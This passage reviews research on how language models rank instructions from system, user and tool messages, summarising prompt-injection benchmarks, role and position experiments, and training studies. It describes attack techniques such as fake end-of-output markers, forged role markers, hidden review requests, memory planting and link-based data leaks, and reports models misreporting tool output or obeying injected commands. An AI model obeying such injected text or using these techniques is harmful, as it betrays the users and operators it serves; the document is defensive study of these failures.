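A model can pass most of the tool tests by refusing to do anything, because passing usually requires only that it not follow the attacker's instruction. McCauley and colleagues therefore had another model check 10,000 passes to see whether the user had also got an answer. It rated 79% of the tasks as fully completed and 17% as substantially completed, so few of the passes were refusals.

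### What makes up the 15-point gap

McCauley and colleagues group their tests into seven categories according to what the higher-authority instruction protects. Each of the two headline figures covers one set of tests and is the equally weighted average of six category averages. Five of the categories appear in both sets.

| What the rule protects | User contradicts system | Tool contradicts user | Difference |
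|---|---|---|---|
| Output format | 84.5% | 49.8% | 34.7 |
| Accurate and complete reporting | 84.5% | 66.7% | 17.8 |
| Confidential information | 82.0% | 80.3% | 1.7 |
| Permission to use tools | 71.0% | 77.7% | −6.7 |
| Permitted targets and settings for a tool | 91.5% | 76.7% | 14.8 |
| Permitted topics and opinions | 93.8% | not tested | – |
| The user's task itself | not tested | 66.6% | – |
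| Average of six categories | 84.6% | 69.6% | 15.0 |

Part of the gap comes from two categories that each appear on only one side. Permitted topics and opinions, the models' best category, raises the system average, and the user's task lowers the tool average. Over the five categories that both sides share, the system average is 82.7% and the tool average is 70.2%, so the gap shrinks to about 12 points.

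Output format accounts for much of the remaining gap. Without it, the averages over four categories are 82.3% and 75.4%, a gap of about 7 points. In the format tests for tool outputs, the attacker asks for changes such as capital letters, an emoji, a disclaimer at the end or a reply in another language. The models resisted the change of language only 45.9% of the time. They were much better at refusing consequential actions, and declined to close other people's support tickets in 94.0% of the relevant tests. This is mildly reassuring, since such actions matter more than unwanted formatting. But the models also did badly when the attacker asked them to misreport what the tool had returned, resisting in only 45.4% of those tests. Misreporting can do real harm, for example when a shop's AI assistant misstates a delivery date because a reviewer told it to.

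For permission to use tools, the gap reverses, and compliance is 6.7 points higher when the conflicting instruction comes from a tool output than when it comes from a user. This result depends heavily on the rule that bans all tools. The system tests in this category ban one named tool, every tool except one, or all tools, and compliance was 89.5%, 70.4% and 53.2% respectively. Without the total ban, the average is about 80%, slightly above the 77.7% for tool outputs. Models seem to have particular trouble when a system message forbids all tools and a user asks for something that needs one. The reversal therefore doesn't show that models generally guard their tools better against web pages than against users.

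The size of the gap also depends on weighting the categories equally. The tool tests include 576 scenarios about format and 48 about confidential information, but each category counts for a sixth of the score. If every scenario counted equally, the tool average would drop to roughly 64% and the system average would barely change, widening the gap to about 20 points. These figures are estimates that assume the different tests within a category have similar scores. Neither weighting is correct, and a business should probably choose its own. For example, a bank that wants to prevent unauthorised transfers has little reason to give output format the same weight as disclosure.

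### Why the gap is not a pure effect of message role

The two sets of tests differ in too many other ways for the 15 points to measure how much more authority models give to the user than to a tool.

The most important difference is how explicitly the prompt states the rule. In the system tests, the system message explicitly forbids the model to use a certain word or language. In many of the tool tests, the user asks for a summary and does not mention emojis or capital letters, so the attacker's instruction is the only one on the subject. The model has to infer from the instruction's source, an email, that the user would not want it followed. A fairer test of the two roles would have the user state the rule as explicitly as the system message does.

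Some of the other differences make one set of tests harder than the other. The scripted refusal in the strictest system tests lowers the system score. Three quarters of the tool tests present the attacker's instruction more elaborately than by adding it to the end of the text, which lowers the tool score. In the appendix's results without a strengthened system message or elaborate presentation, average compliance is about 78% in the system tests and 70.5% in the tool tests, a gap of about 7 points even with the output format tests included.

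The requests also differ. To test whether models protect confidential information from users, McCauley and colleagues have users ask for customer data and for raw tool output. In the tool version of the test, the attacker asks for local file names or the details of other people's support tickets. If file names are easier for models to protect than customer data, the scores will differ for reasons unrelated to roles. Isolating the effect of the role would require placing the same instruction in different parts of the prompt.

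The benchmark therefore gives good evidence that a model's score against users poorly predicts its score against tools. The reasoning version of Grok 4.20, for example, complied 92.7% of the time in the system tests but only 61.2% in the tool tests.

### Which models show the gap

The best models show almost no gap between the system and tool tests. Among the seven configurations with the highest overall scores, compliance averages about 95% in the system tests and 97% in the tool tests. Among the seven with the lowest scores, it averages 69% and 34%. Some of this contrast is inevitable, because near-perfect models have little room for a gap. Still, the 15-point average gap comes mostly from the weaker models. The most extreme case is Qwen 3 235B-A22B, which kept to the system message 60.4% of the time but resisted tool outputs only 5.4% of the time.

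Five models reverse the order and do better against tools than against users.

| Model | User contradicts system | Tool contradicts user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.2% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.6% | 92.2% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 56.4% | 57.7% |

Four of the five models come from Anthropic, whose constitution describes only a loose order between operators and users but gives tool outputs no authority. A model trained on that view would plausibly resist instructions in web pages more than instructions from users. But the benchmark can't show that this is the cause, and the later Claude Opus 4.7 has nearly equal scores, at 97.5% and 97.0%. The result for GLM 4.7 Flash is less interesting because its difference of 1.3 points is within the variation between its five runs.

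The perfect scores also may not hold for other attacks or newer models. McCauley and colleagues generated the attacks from fixed templates and did not adapt them to each model, so 100.0% means only that none of these templates worked. The newest models in the study are GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and their developers have since released others. One of these, Claude Opus 5, followed forged user messages in tool output about as often as it followed real user messages in the tests by Edelman and colleagues.

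Closed models did better than open ones, whose weights anyone can download, especially in the tool tests. The 19 closed configurations averaged 88.7% in the system tests and 79.3% in the tool tests, while the 13 open ones averaged 78.6% and 55.5%. Without two very low-scoring Qwen models, the open average in the tool tests would still be only about 64%. The gap is more likely to come from differences in how much companies train their models to resist injected instructions than from openness itself. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, scored 95.6% and 93.0% with reasoning switched on, while Nova 2 Lite, a closed model from Amazon, scored 77.7% and 32.6%.

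Private reasoning usually helped, and it helped most in the tool tests.

| Model | System tests, no reasoning | System tests, reasoning | Tool tests, no reasoning | Tool tests, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 94.0% | 98.3% | 81.2% | 97.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 92.3% | 95.6% | 77.7% | 93.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 84.4% | 91.2% | 57.8% | 83.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 71.7% | 92.7% | 53.2% | 61.2% |

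For GPT 5.4, medium reasoning effort reduced the gap from about 13 points to 1. Both Gemma models show a similar change, but the reasoning version of Grok 4.20 improved much more against users than against tools. At least for GPT 5.4 and the two Gemma models, nearly everything except the reasoning setting stays the same, so the comparison suggests that these models can often recognise an unauthorised instruction but fail to do so when they answer at once.

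### Stricter system messages

Rewriting the system message is the easiest way for developers to respond to these problems, so McCauley and colleagues wrote every test at three levels of strictness. In the system tests, the plain version just states the rule. The second also tells the model to ignore attempts to override the rule and closes off loopholes such as encoding the forbidden content. The third adds the scripted refusal. In the tool tests, the plain version contains no warning about tool outputs, the second briefly states that they are untrusted, and the third explains prompt injection in detail.

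| Average compliance | Plain | Stricter | Strictest |
|---|---|---|---|
| User contradicts system | 78.3% | 93.2% | 85.0% |
| Tool contradicts user | 63.4% | 69.3% | 76.2% |

The second version worked very well against users, raising compliance by about 15 points. The apparent decline at the strictest level probably results from requiring the scripted refusal. DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 88.6% to 41.1%, but it did not necessarily break the rule itself more often.

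Compliance rose more slowly against tool outputs, and the benefit of a warning varied widely between models. With no warning, compliance was 31.0% for the reasoning version of Grok 4.20 and 31.6% for Nova 2 Lite. With the detailed warning, Grok's compliance rose to 88.9% but Nova's only to 35.2%. Qwen 3 235B-A22B barely changed, going from 5.4% to 5.5%. A warning can only help a model that can connect it to the text it reads later, and compliance without a warning doesn't indicate which models can do this.

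This partly contradicts the finding in *IHEval* that stating the order of authority barely helps. The difference may be due to the newer models or to the warnings, which explain in detail what a prompt injection is and so give the model more information than a general ranking of message roles.

The user's wording had a smaller effect. Compliance with the system message was 85.8% when users asked openly for something forbidden and 83.1% when they made an innocent-looking request that led to it. In the tool tests, compliance was 67.7% when users named the tool and 71.6% when they described the result they wanted. McCauley and colleagues suggest that a clear goal gives the model something to return to after reading the attacker's text.

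### How the injected text looks

McCauley and colleagues also presented each injected instruction in four ways, each building on the last. The first appends the instruction to the tool's normal output. The second adds formatting that makes the instruction appear to come after the end of that output. The third adds a short summary of the genuine content, as though someone had read it and moved on. The fourth also asks the model to pause its current task.

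Average compliance fell from 75.4% for the plain version to 69.6% with the false ending. The summary made no difference on average, and the request to pause the task lowered compliance to 64.0%. The attacker's demand stayed the same throughout, so the 11-point drop comes entirely from presentation. The false ending probably works because it makes it harder for the model to tell where one part of the prompt stops and another begins.

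Models differed here as well. Nova 2 Lite's compliance dropped from 46.2% with the plain version to 12.4% with the most elaborate one. Compliance rose from 50.6% to 77.2% for the reasoning version of Grok 4.20, perhaps because the elaborate version looks more like an attack. The detailed warning in the system message cut the average difference between the two versions from 14.8 points to 7.9. It nearly removed the difference for the reasoning version of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, whose compliance with the most elaborate version rose from 45.7% to 93.5%.

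### Requests that fit the user's task

The low scores for output format suggest that models are more likely to follow an injected instruction if they can still do what the user asked. An informal study submitted to an online forum in 2026 tested this more directly on 16 large open models. The user asked an everyday question, such as what the weather was like, and the tool returned a normal answer with an extra line at the end. In one condition, the extra line asked the model to include a meaningless code in its reply. In the other, it asked the model to ignore the question and reply with only the code. Each condition had 96 trials, six per model.

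The models included the code alongside their answer in 85 of 96 trials (88.5%). When asked to abandon the question, they did so in 33 of 96 (34.4%). A more aggressive version of that request succeeded in 37 of 96 (38.5%), so an aggressive tone seems to have made little difference.

This is weaker evidence than the benchmark, partly because of its size. The forum also automatically rejected the write-up under a rule against text written with the help of language models. In addition, the line that asked for an addition was written as a note from the system, while the calm request to abandon the question was not, so some of the 54-point difference could come from the false claim of authority rather than from the size of the demand.

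The benchmark by McCauley and colleagues found a similar but smaller difference. The models failed about 50% of the tests in which the attacker wanted a change of format, which usually leaves the task intact, and about 33% of those in which the attacker tried to replace or obstruct the task. Compatibility with the task can't fully explain the results, however. Closing someone else's support ticket is compatible with summarising one, but the models nearly always refused to do it. In a similar case from the forum study, a support ticket contained an instruction to issue an unjustified refund. The models issued the refund in 34 of 144 trials, or 23.6%, far below the 88.5% for adding a harmless code. Whether models follow an instruction appears to depend on both how much it would interfere with the user's task and how much damage it would do.

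One result from the benchmark seems to conflict with this. Asking the model to pause its task made injections more successful on average, whereas in the forum study, demanding that it abandon the task made them less successful. However, the benchmark's request comes after a false ending and reads as if the user has changed their mind, which users are entitled to do, while the forum study's demand is plainly part of the weather report. A model could reasonably treat the same demand differently depending on whom it appears to come from.

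The forum study also exposed a weakness that may affect every experiment of this kind: a model may obey an instruction because it thinks the tester wants it to. One model, Qwen 3.5, identified the extra line as a prompt injection in 62 of 86 trials but still complied in 39 of the 86. In some of its reasoning, it guessed that it was being tested and that the tester wanted to see the code. A meaningless code is an obvious sign of a test, as are some benchmark instructions, such as replacing every space with an underscore. Obedience for this reason is weak evidence of what a model would do with a real email.

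### More than three or four levels

Applications often have more sources of instructions than there are message roles. In a group chat, an administrator and an ordinary member both write under the user tag, although the administrator may have more authority. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Jingyu Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can follow a priority order with many more levels. They put a numbered label around each instruction and told the model that, when instructions conflict, the one with the lowest number takes priority.

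The benchmark has 853 tasks. In the 427 coding tasks, the model has to write a working program while following 12 style instructions, each with a numbered priority level. If one instruction asks for two-space indentation and another for tabs, the model has to follow the one with the lower number. The other 426 tasks come from the prompts of 46 real agents and have up to seven levels. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of all tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 33.2%.

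These figures are much lower than the scores of over 90% that GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 achieved in the tests by McCauley and colleagues, but the scoring is much stricter. A model passes a task only if it follows every instruction that should take precedence, and a coding task has six of these on average. If a model followed each one 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass about 61% of the tasks (0.92⁶ ≈ 0.61). GPT-5.4 passed 60.9% of the coding tasks at high reasoning effort, so its success rate on individual conflicts may be fairly high. Without reasoning, it passed only 15.5%.

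Zhang and colleagues tested whether the number of levels matters by comparing coding tasks with 6, 8 and 12 levels, keeping the number of winning instructions the same. Between 6 and 12 levels, accuracy fell by 6.8 points for the least affected model and by 24.1 points for the most affected, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers conclude that current models do not cope well with many levels. But the tasks with 6 levels contained no conflicts, and those with 12 had up to 11. Part of the drop must come from having any conflicts to resolve, and the experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of extra levels.

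The results also depended on how the labels expressed the order. When the researchers replaced the ranks with scores in which the highest number takes priority, accuracy on the coding tasks fell by 8.4 points for GPT-5.4 and 8.0 for Opus 4.6. In another test, they changed each score by up to three without altering the order. This should have made no difference, but GPT-5.4's result changed on 16.4% of the tasks. Some of those changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

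All the conflicts in this benchmark are between instructions in the same message, so it does not compare message roles. It is more relevant to developers who want to add their own labels because there are few roles. A further weakness of such labels, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, is that an attacker could put a high-priority one around a malicious instruction, since a numbered label is ordinary text, unlike a role tag. The benchmark assumes that only trusted parties write the labels, so it doesn't measure how often this attack would work.

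## Experiments that move the same instruction from one part to another

The benchmark by McCauley and colleagues couldn't isolate the effect of message role, because its user messages and tool messages contained different instructions. A researcher can isolate it by putting the same instruction in different parts of the prompt, as in the example of the shop's spring sale. If the model follows the instruction more often in one part than in another, the wording can't be the reason.

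An experiment that moves an instruction between parts of the prompt has to hold other factors constant. Moving an instruction from the system message to a tool result also moves it from the start of the prompt towards the end, often puts it in a separate message, and may add a label such as "returned by the tool". Any of these changes could affect the outcome. The model also has to receive the instruction in both conditions, but an agent that chooses its own tools may not call the one that returns it. Few experiments control for all of these factors.

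### Early comparisons of message roles

Estévez (2025), in *Where You Inject Matters*, tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for the security company NCC Group. The model had to answer a user's question from background text. That text contained an instruction to summarise the conversation, encode the summary and print it inside a web link, a common way to leak data. Estévez ran the test 100 times with the text in each of three roles. The attack succeeded in 92% of runs in the assistant role, 86% in the system role and 52% in the user role.

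The gap between system and user is far too large to be due to chance, and it fits the intended order of authority. The gap between assistant and system could easily be due to chance. Estévez recommends keeping outside data in the user role and warns that developers often put it in assistant or system messages. Researchers studying website chatbots have made a similar comparison. The NCC Group test used only one model and one attack, and repeating the same prompt 100 times doesn't show whether a different attack would produce the same ranking. The test also left out the tool role.

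Dave Fisher, who ran the 2026 forum study of harmless codes and unjustified refunds, compared the tool and user roles on Claude Opus 5. A tool result about the weather ended with an instruction to ignore the question and reply only with a code. The model ignored the instruction in all six trials. When Fisher sent the same text as a user message, keeping the four-message layout, the model obeyed in all six. Both responses were correct, because users are entitled to change their request, while instructions in a weather result have no authority.

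If the role made no difference, a split of six out of six in one role and zero out of six in the other would occur by chance only about once in 460 times. But six trials are too few to measure the size of the effect well. Six out of six is compatible with a true rate as low as 61%, and zero out of six with one as high as 39%, which would still make a model easy to attack. All the trials also used the same question and the same code. Fisher found and corrected four errors in the study's design and scoring, including one that counted models as obeying when they quoted the code while refusing to follow the instruction.

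### Wrapping untrusted text as a tool result

If models give tool results less authority than user messages, developers should be able to protect a model by presenting untrusted text as a tool result. Gros and Gleave expected this to work when they tested seven models as judges. One layout put everything in a single user message, and a second presented the candidate's text as a mock tool result. A third only moved the judge's instructions to the system message. They also tested the second and third layouts with a warning not to trust the candidate's text.

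An attacking model searched for attacks separately in each layout. It proposed a text and revised it based on how well it worked on 20 test items, for seven rounds in all. The best text from each of the 18 searches was then tested on 60 new items. Because the injected text differed between layouts, the experiment doesn't strictly isolate the effect of placement. But searching separately keeps a layout from looking safe merely because the attacks suited another one.

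The table shows how the average attack success rate changed when the candidate's text moved from the user message to a mock tool result. The judge's instructions stayed in the system message. An asterisk marks a difference whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

| Judge | Maths answer, right or wrong | Marks out of ten | Better of two responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 43% → 60% | 15% → 12% | 3% → 8% |
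| GPT-5.4-mini | 75% → 97%* | 23% → 17% | 4% → 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66% → 91%* | 80% → 82% | 2% → 1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% → 91%* | excluded | 1% → 4%* |
| Gemma 4 26B | 26% → 53%* | 37% → 60%* | 4% → 7% |
| Qwen3.5-flash | 52% → 80%* | 65% → 66% | 4% → 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91% → 100%* | 42% → 96%* | 14% → 53%* |

On the maths task, the tool wrapping made every judge easier to fool. On the other two tasks, most models changed little, but Qwen3-8B became much easier to fool. Part of its 38-point rise on the comparison task probably comes from the layout itself, because its verdicts shifted by about 20 points in the wrapped layouts even with ordinary responses. For most other models, the layout made little difference to ordinary inputs.

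Gros and Gleave made three such comparisons for each model and task, including one between the two layouts with warnings. Of the 60 they could report, wrapping clearly did harm in 29, clearly helped in one and had no clear effect in 30. If wrapping had no effect, about three of the 60 confidence intervals would exclude zero by chance. Chance could therefore easily explain the one improvement, for Gemma 4 on the maths task with warnings, but not the 29 cases of harm.

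The warnings did not fix the method. In the user-message layout, a warning reduced GPT-5.4's failure rate on the maths task from 43% to 2%, but when the text was in a tool result, the rate was 63% even with a warning. By contrast, Sonnet 4.6's rate in the wrapped layout fell from 91% to 28% when Gros and Gleave added the warning.

Many of the successful attacks on the maths task included a claim that an earlier check had verified the answer. Gros and Gleave suggest that models learn in training to trust tool results, because search results and program outputs are usually accurate. If so, a model could correctly ignore instructions in a tool result and still accept a false statement there. This would reconcile their finding with Fisher's, since Fisher's tool result contained only an instruction. Gros and Gleave also cite an earlier test in which only 1% of injections in a dummy tool's output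 worked on GPT-4o-mini, but that test used a simple, unoptimised attack.

Some details of the set-up affect the results. On the marks-out-of-ten task, the scoring program took the first score it found, so an attack could succeed by getting the judge to quote a "10" before giving its real mark. When Gros and Gleave repeated the searches with a program that took the last score, attacks often succeeded much less, but wrapping now did clear harm in 11 of 18 comparisons. Private reasoning also made the model more resistant to attack. GPT-5.4-mini's failure rate on the wrapped maths task was 97% without reasoning and 27% with medium reasoning. However, the attacks came from searches against the model without reasoning, and a new search might have found better ones.

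Besides changing the role tag, the wrapped layout adds a description of the tool and a record of a call to it, and it puts the candidate's text in a separate message at the end of the prompt. The experiment is good evidence that developers shouldn't rely on this method, but it can't show that the tool tag itself causes the harm.

### Separating the role from the position

In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) varied these features separately. They used 1,080 ordinary tasks, such as saving a file or running a check, each with up to five instructions that a model cannot follow together, such as instructions that name different folders. Claude Opus 5 agents wrote the tasks, and the researchers reviewed them. They then tested 14 open models from Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5 families and OpenAI's gpt-oss family. They ran the Qwen models with reasoning on and off,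 which gave 26 configurations and almost 1.9 million replies.

One experiment placed two conflicting lines, in both orders, either in the same message or in two separate messages. Another sent the developer's policy either as a real system message or as a user message with the same wording and the same label, "Operator policy for this deployment". The table gives the range of results across the configurations in each family. For gpt-oss, "system" here means the developer message, which has the same function.

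| Result | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of two lines wins, same message | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
| First of two lines wins, separate messages | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
| System line, sent first, beats a later line | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |
| Change from using the real system role, tool and file tasks | −49 to −6 points | −30 to −9 points | −14 to −11 points |
| Change from using the real system role, format tasks | −4 to +3 points | −4 to +13 points | +11 to +14 points |

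When conflicting instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first line in every configuration. When they were in separate messages, the result depended on the model family. Qwen 3 mostly followed the last message, even when the earlier one was the system message. In gpt-oss, the order of messages from different sources hardly mattered, and the model usually followed the developer message. Qwen 3.5 was in between. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank developer messages above user messages, which may well explain the difference, but the families also differ in chat format and in other ways.

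The clearest evidence that the role tag matters comes from gpt-oss with the policy placed after the competing line. The model followed the policy over the competing line about 88% of the time when the policy was a real developer message, and 54% to 63% of the time when it was a labelled user message. The text and its position were identical, so the tag must account for most of this difference.

On tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, a policy sent first did worse as a system message than as a user message in all 26 configurations. The placement of the tool descriptions may explain this, rather than a failure of the instruction hierarchy. The chat templates of all three model families insert descriptions of the available tools into the system or developer message, so a policy in that message sits beside them, while a policy in a user message comes after them. On the format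 tasks, which offered no tools for doing the task, no configuration showed a clear drop. The experiment could not move the policy between messages without also changing its position relative to the tool descriptions.

Laddha and colleagues also compared instructions from users with instructions from tools. When the two conflicted, the user's instruction won between 53% and 79% of the time. But in 23 of the 26 configurations, the models also followed an instruction clearly more often when it came from the user than from a tool, by as much as 25 percentage points, even when nothing contradicted it. Some of the user's advantage therefore comes from placement and doesn't depend on a conflict.

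These percentages include only replies that followed one of the competing instructions. The larger gpt-oss model often asked a question instead of acting, and if those replies count as losses, its developer line won 51% of the time instead of 76%. Placing the instructions inside realistic text, such as a 200-word system prompt, lowered the success rate of the gpt-oss developer line by a further 15 to 30 points. The instructions were harmless and mostly one line long, and the researchers tested no closed models, so the results are weak evidence of how a commercial assistant would handle an attack.

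They do suggest another explanation for the mock-tool results. Qwen3-8B, one of the models that wrapping harmed most, followed the later of two messages about 84% of the time in this study. Wrapping moved the attacker's text into a message at the end of the prompt, so the new position may have mattered as much as the tool label.

### Where the text sits in a document

System text normally comes first and tool text arrives later, so any general preference for early or late text would look like a preference for a role. Ye and colleagues find that models treat an early position as a sign that text comes from the system. The evidence on which position is strongest is contradictory.

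*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models that write compliance documents from technical sources. Injections placed inside the source document succeeded 57.0% of the time, compared with 73.2% for those at the end of the prompt. Because the injections at the end were also outside the document, this comparison can't separate the effect of position from the effect of being inside the document.

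*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) is one of two studies that moved an injection within a document. In its experiment, Gemini 3 Flash reviewed research papers that contained hidden requests for a good review. Requests at the bottom of a paper worked much better than requests at the top, a quarter of the way down or in the middle. The wording mattered even more than the position, and the strongest wording raised the score of every paper that had originally scored below 8.

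*Hidden in Memory* (2026) found the reverse. It tested attacks that use a document to plant false memories in an assistant. With Kimi K2.6, an open model, one type of attack succeeded 6% of the time at the very start of the document and 3% at the very end, but 53% to 61% at three points in between. GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern much more weakly, with rates from 3% to 8%. The tests used adaptive attacks and included a defence that marks untrusted text. With such a defence, text at the edge of a document may be easier to recognise as an addition, which could explain why the two studies disagree.

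An attacker doesn't need a general rule for which position works best and can try several. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) trained an attacker to choose both the wording of an injection and its place in an agent's environment. This attacker succeeded more often than one that optimised only the wording. A test that uses one fixed position will therefore tend to underestimate the risk.

### Longer prompts and conversations

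A real prompt may contain far more text than a test prompt. In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested injections in prompts of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens, for tasks such as screening CVs and summarising emails. Simple attacks often got past leading defences, and the researchers conclude that tests on short prompts greatly overestimate how well those defences work. But long and short benchmarks usually differ in their tasks as well as their length. *MINE* (2026) takes 694 questions with short passages and expands the text around each answer to make passages of about 4,000 words. Each question then has a short and a long version, which makes it much easier to attribute a difference in attack success to length.

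Conversation length also affects how well models follow instructions, even without an attack. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) found in *SEQUOR* that models became steadily worse at following even a single constraint from the user as a conversation grew longer, with drops of more than 11%. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes earlier work in which models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds. One proposed explanation is that the system message influences the model less as other text accumulates.

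The decline may eventually stop. In *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), adherence levelled off after the second turn. *Drift No More?* (2025) gives an example in which Llama 3.1-8B broke its word limit in the second and third turns, as conflicting style requests built up. A reminder of the original constraints in the fourth turn brought it back within the limit. Similarly, Laddha and colleagues found that moving the system line after the competing line raised the system line's success by 20 to 48 points in Qwen 3. A developer can therefore strengthen a rule by repeating it late in the prompt, although a late injection may benefit in the same way.

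A low rate of compliance with the system message in a long conversation is hard to interpret. The model may follow the user's instruction instead because of its role, because it is recent, or because the system message was 20 turns ago. Only an experiment that puts the same instruction in both roles at the same point in the conversation can separate these explanations.

### Instructions that an agent never reaches

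Position has a further effect on agents, because an agent that finishes early never sees text that would have arrived later. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) placed an injected instruction in the result of one of the first five tool calls. The 20 tasks included checking a calendar and summarising a financial report, and the injections asked the agent to take actions such as sending the data to a stranger. An attack counted as successful only if the attacker's address, file path or other target appeared in a tool call the agent made.

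With GPT-4o-mini, the success rate fell from 60% at the first call to 20%, 10%, 0% and 0% at later calls. The agent seems to become safer as it works. Rashidi then compared the number of steps the agent took with the instruction's position, to estimate how often the instruction had reached the agent.

| Call with the instruction | Never reached | Reached, not followed | Followed | Followed when reached |
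|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 6 | 12 | 67% |
| Second | 13 | 3 | 4 | 57% |
| Third | 13 | 5 | 2 | 29% |
| Fourth | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Fifth | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The success rate is the probability that the agent reaches the instruction multiplied by the probability that it follows the instruction once reached. This is 0.90 × 0.67 = 0.60 at the first call and 0.35 × 0.57 = 0.20 at the second. Most of the drop occurs because the agent reaches the instruction less often. In one task, the agent answered a question about the week's meetings after checking the calendar once, so it never opened the contact list that contained the attack. No task needed more than three tool calls, so the agent could reach the fourth and fifth positions only by making unnecessary calls.

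The values in the last column also fall, and Rashidi suggests that an agent may become harder to distract once it has made progress on a task. But the agent reached the second and third positions only seven times each, so the difference between 67% and 29% could easily be due to chance. The counts are also estimates, because an agent that takes three steps has not necessarily called the third tool on the list.

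The attack never succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 at any position. At the first position, however, the model made no tool calls in nine of the 20 trials, so it could not have seen the attack in those trials. In the other 11, it probably saw the instruction and didn't follow it. A result of 0 out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate of up to 16.1%, and 0 out of 11 with one of about 26%. A business that needs its agent to use tools every time can't rely on skipped tool calls for protection.

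Setting GPT-4o-mini's turn limit to three, five or seven made almost no difference, because it usually finished before reaching the limit. Longer tasks could give a different result, since the agent would have to read more tool outputs. *ToolHazard* (2026) also found that injections succeed more often when an agent meets them at an earlier step, but that within a single tool response they work better in later fields.

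Telling a web agent which section of a site to read can also affect how often injections succeed. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) placed injections in different sections of a simulated networking site. Those in the "About" section succeeded 52% of the time when the user gave only a goal, and 59% when the user sent the agent to that section. Directing the agent to other sections made little difference or lowered the success rate.

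Most of the text that researchers moved in these experiments did not imitate another part of the prompt. The role tag affects whether at least some models, including Claude Opus 5 and gpt-oss, obey such text, though position can matter as much or more. Attackers can also write text that imitates another role, which experiments that only move plain wording do not test. When Fisher added fake role markers to the tool result, Opus 5 began to obey some of the instructions it had previously ignored.

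## How models internally track who wrote each part

When fake role markers got Claude Opus 5 to obey instructions in a tool result, the model may have misidentified the text as a user message, or it may have identified it as tool output and obeyed anyway. Both lead to the same behaviour, so we can't tell which occurred by counting obeyed instructions.

The right defense depends on whether a model mistakes who wrote a piece of text or gives the writer too much authority. Suppose a line in a review gets a kettle shop's assistant to recommend a rival. If the assistant attributed the line to the customer, a rule that reviewers have no authority won't help, because the assistant won't apply it to that line. If it attributed the line correctly but gave it too much weight, clearer labels won't help, and the developer has to train the assistant to respect the order of authority.

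It can also be unclear why a model ignores a planted command. It may do so because the command arrived in a tool result, which Ye and colleagues call "role perception", or because the command resembles attacks from training, which they call "attack memorization". They argue that only role perception should work against unfamiliar attacks. To separate these explanations, researchers have trained models under controlled conditions and measured what happens inside them.

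### Shortcuts that models learn in training

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, tested whether training against prompt injection teaches a model to tell roles apart. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the kind of data developers use to teach the instruction hierarchy. They then gave it system messages with rules about what to refuse, such as requests for specific investment advice, and user messages that made those requests. An instruction to ignore the rules appeared in the user message in the first version and in the system message in the second. A model that follows the hierarchy should refuse in the first version and comply in the second, because developers can lift their own rules.

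The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time in the first version and 99.2% in the second, while the original model refused 100% and 74% of the time. The training had therefore made GPT-3.5 less sensitive to roles. It had probably learned to refuse whenever it saw a line of that kind, whoever wrote it. The test used only 50 prompts, and a system message that states a rule and then cancels it is odd enough that refusing isn't clearly wrong.

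For their main experiments, Wang and colleagues kept attacks out of the training data so that the models couldn't memorise them. They wrote about 2,300 examples in which the system message sets a task and the user message could be read either as material for that task or as a new request. In one example, the system message asks whether a question concerns a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user writes "What if humans could live forever?" The correct reply is "Hypothetical" rather than an answer to the user's question.

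They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on these examples and tested it as a password checker against users who tried to extract its instructions or force it to grant access. The table shows how often each version resisted. The last two columns are for two attempts to improve on the basic training.

| Attack | Original model | Basic training | With swapped examples | With position gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction through a summary | 10% | 90% | 94% | 85% |
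| Extraction through a request to ignore instructions | 0% | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| Extraction, attacks from an online game | 4% | 33% | 96% | 62% |
| Forced access, attacks from the same game | 4% | 33% | 72% | 37% |

The basic training seemed to work well against the first two attacks, but the model sometimes obeyed users who asked for a grammar check, a task much like those in the training system messages. It seemed to be using the type of task as a shortcut for identifying instructions. Wang and colleagues tested this by swapping the contents of the system and user messages. A model that relied on the role tags should have changed its answers, but the answers stayed largely the same. Adding swapped examples to the training data weakened this shortcut and produced the much better results under "With swapped examples".

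The improved model also relied on another shortcut. When the researchers put a few general sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", before the main instruction in the system message, the model often followed the user's attack. The same sentences did much less harm when they came after the main instruction, still within the system message. In a simplified test, the first few insertions cut the model's accuracy from 100% to below 50%.

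General sentences have a meaning of their own, so the researchers also tried inserting blank tokens. Then they changed only the position IDs, the numbers that mark each token's place in the prompt. Both changes gradually stopped the model from treating the main instruction as an instruction. It had learned to give special authority to whatever came near the start of the text. Wang and colleagues suspect that models are very good at marking the first tokens of a text and much worse at using role markers, which are rare in the text models first learn from.

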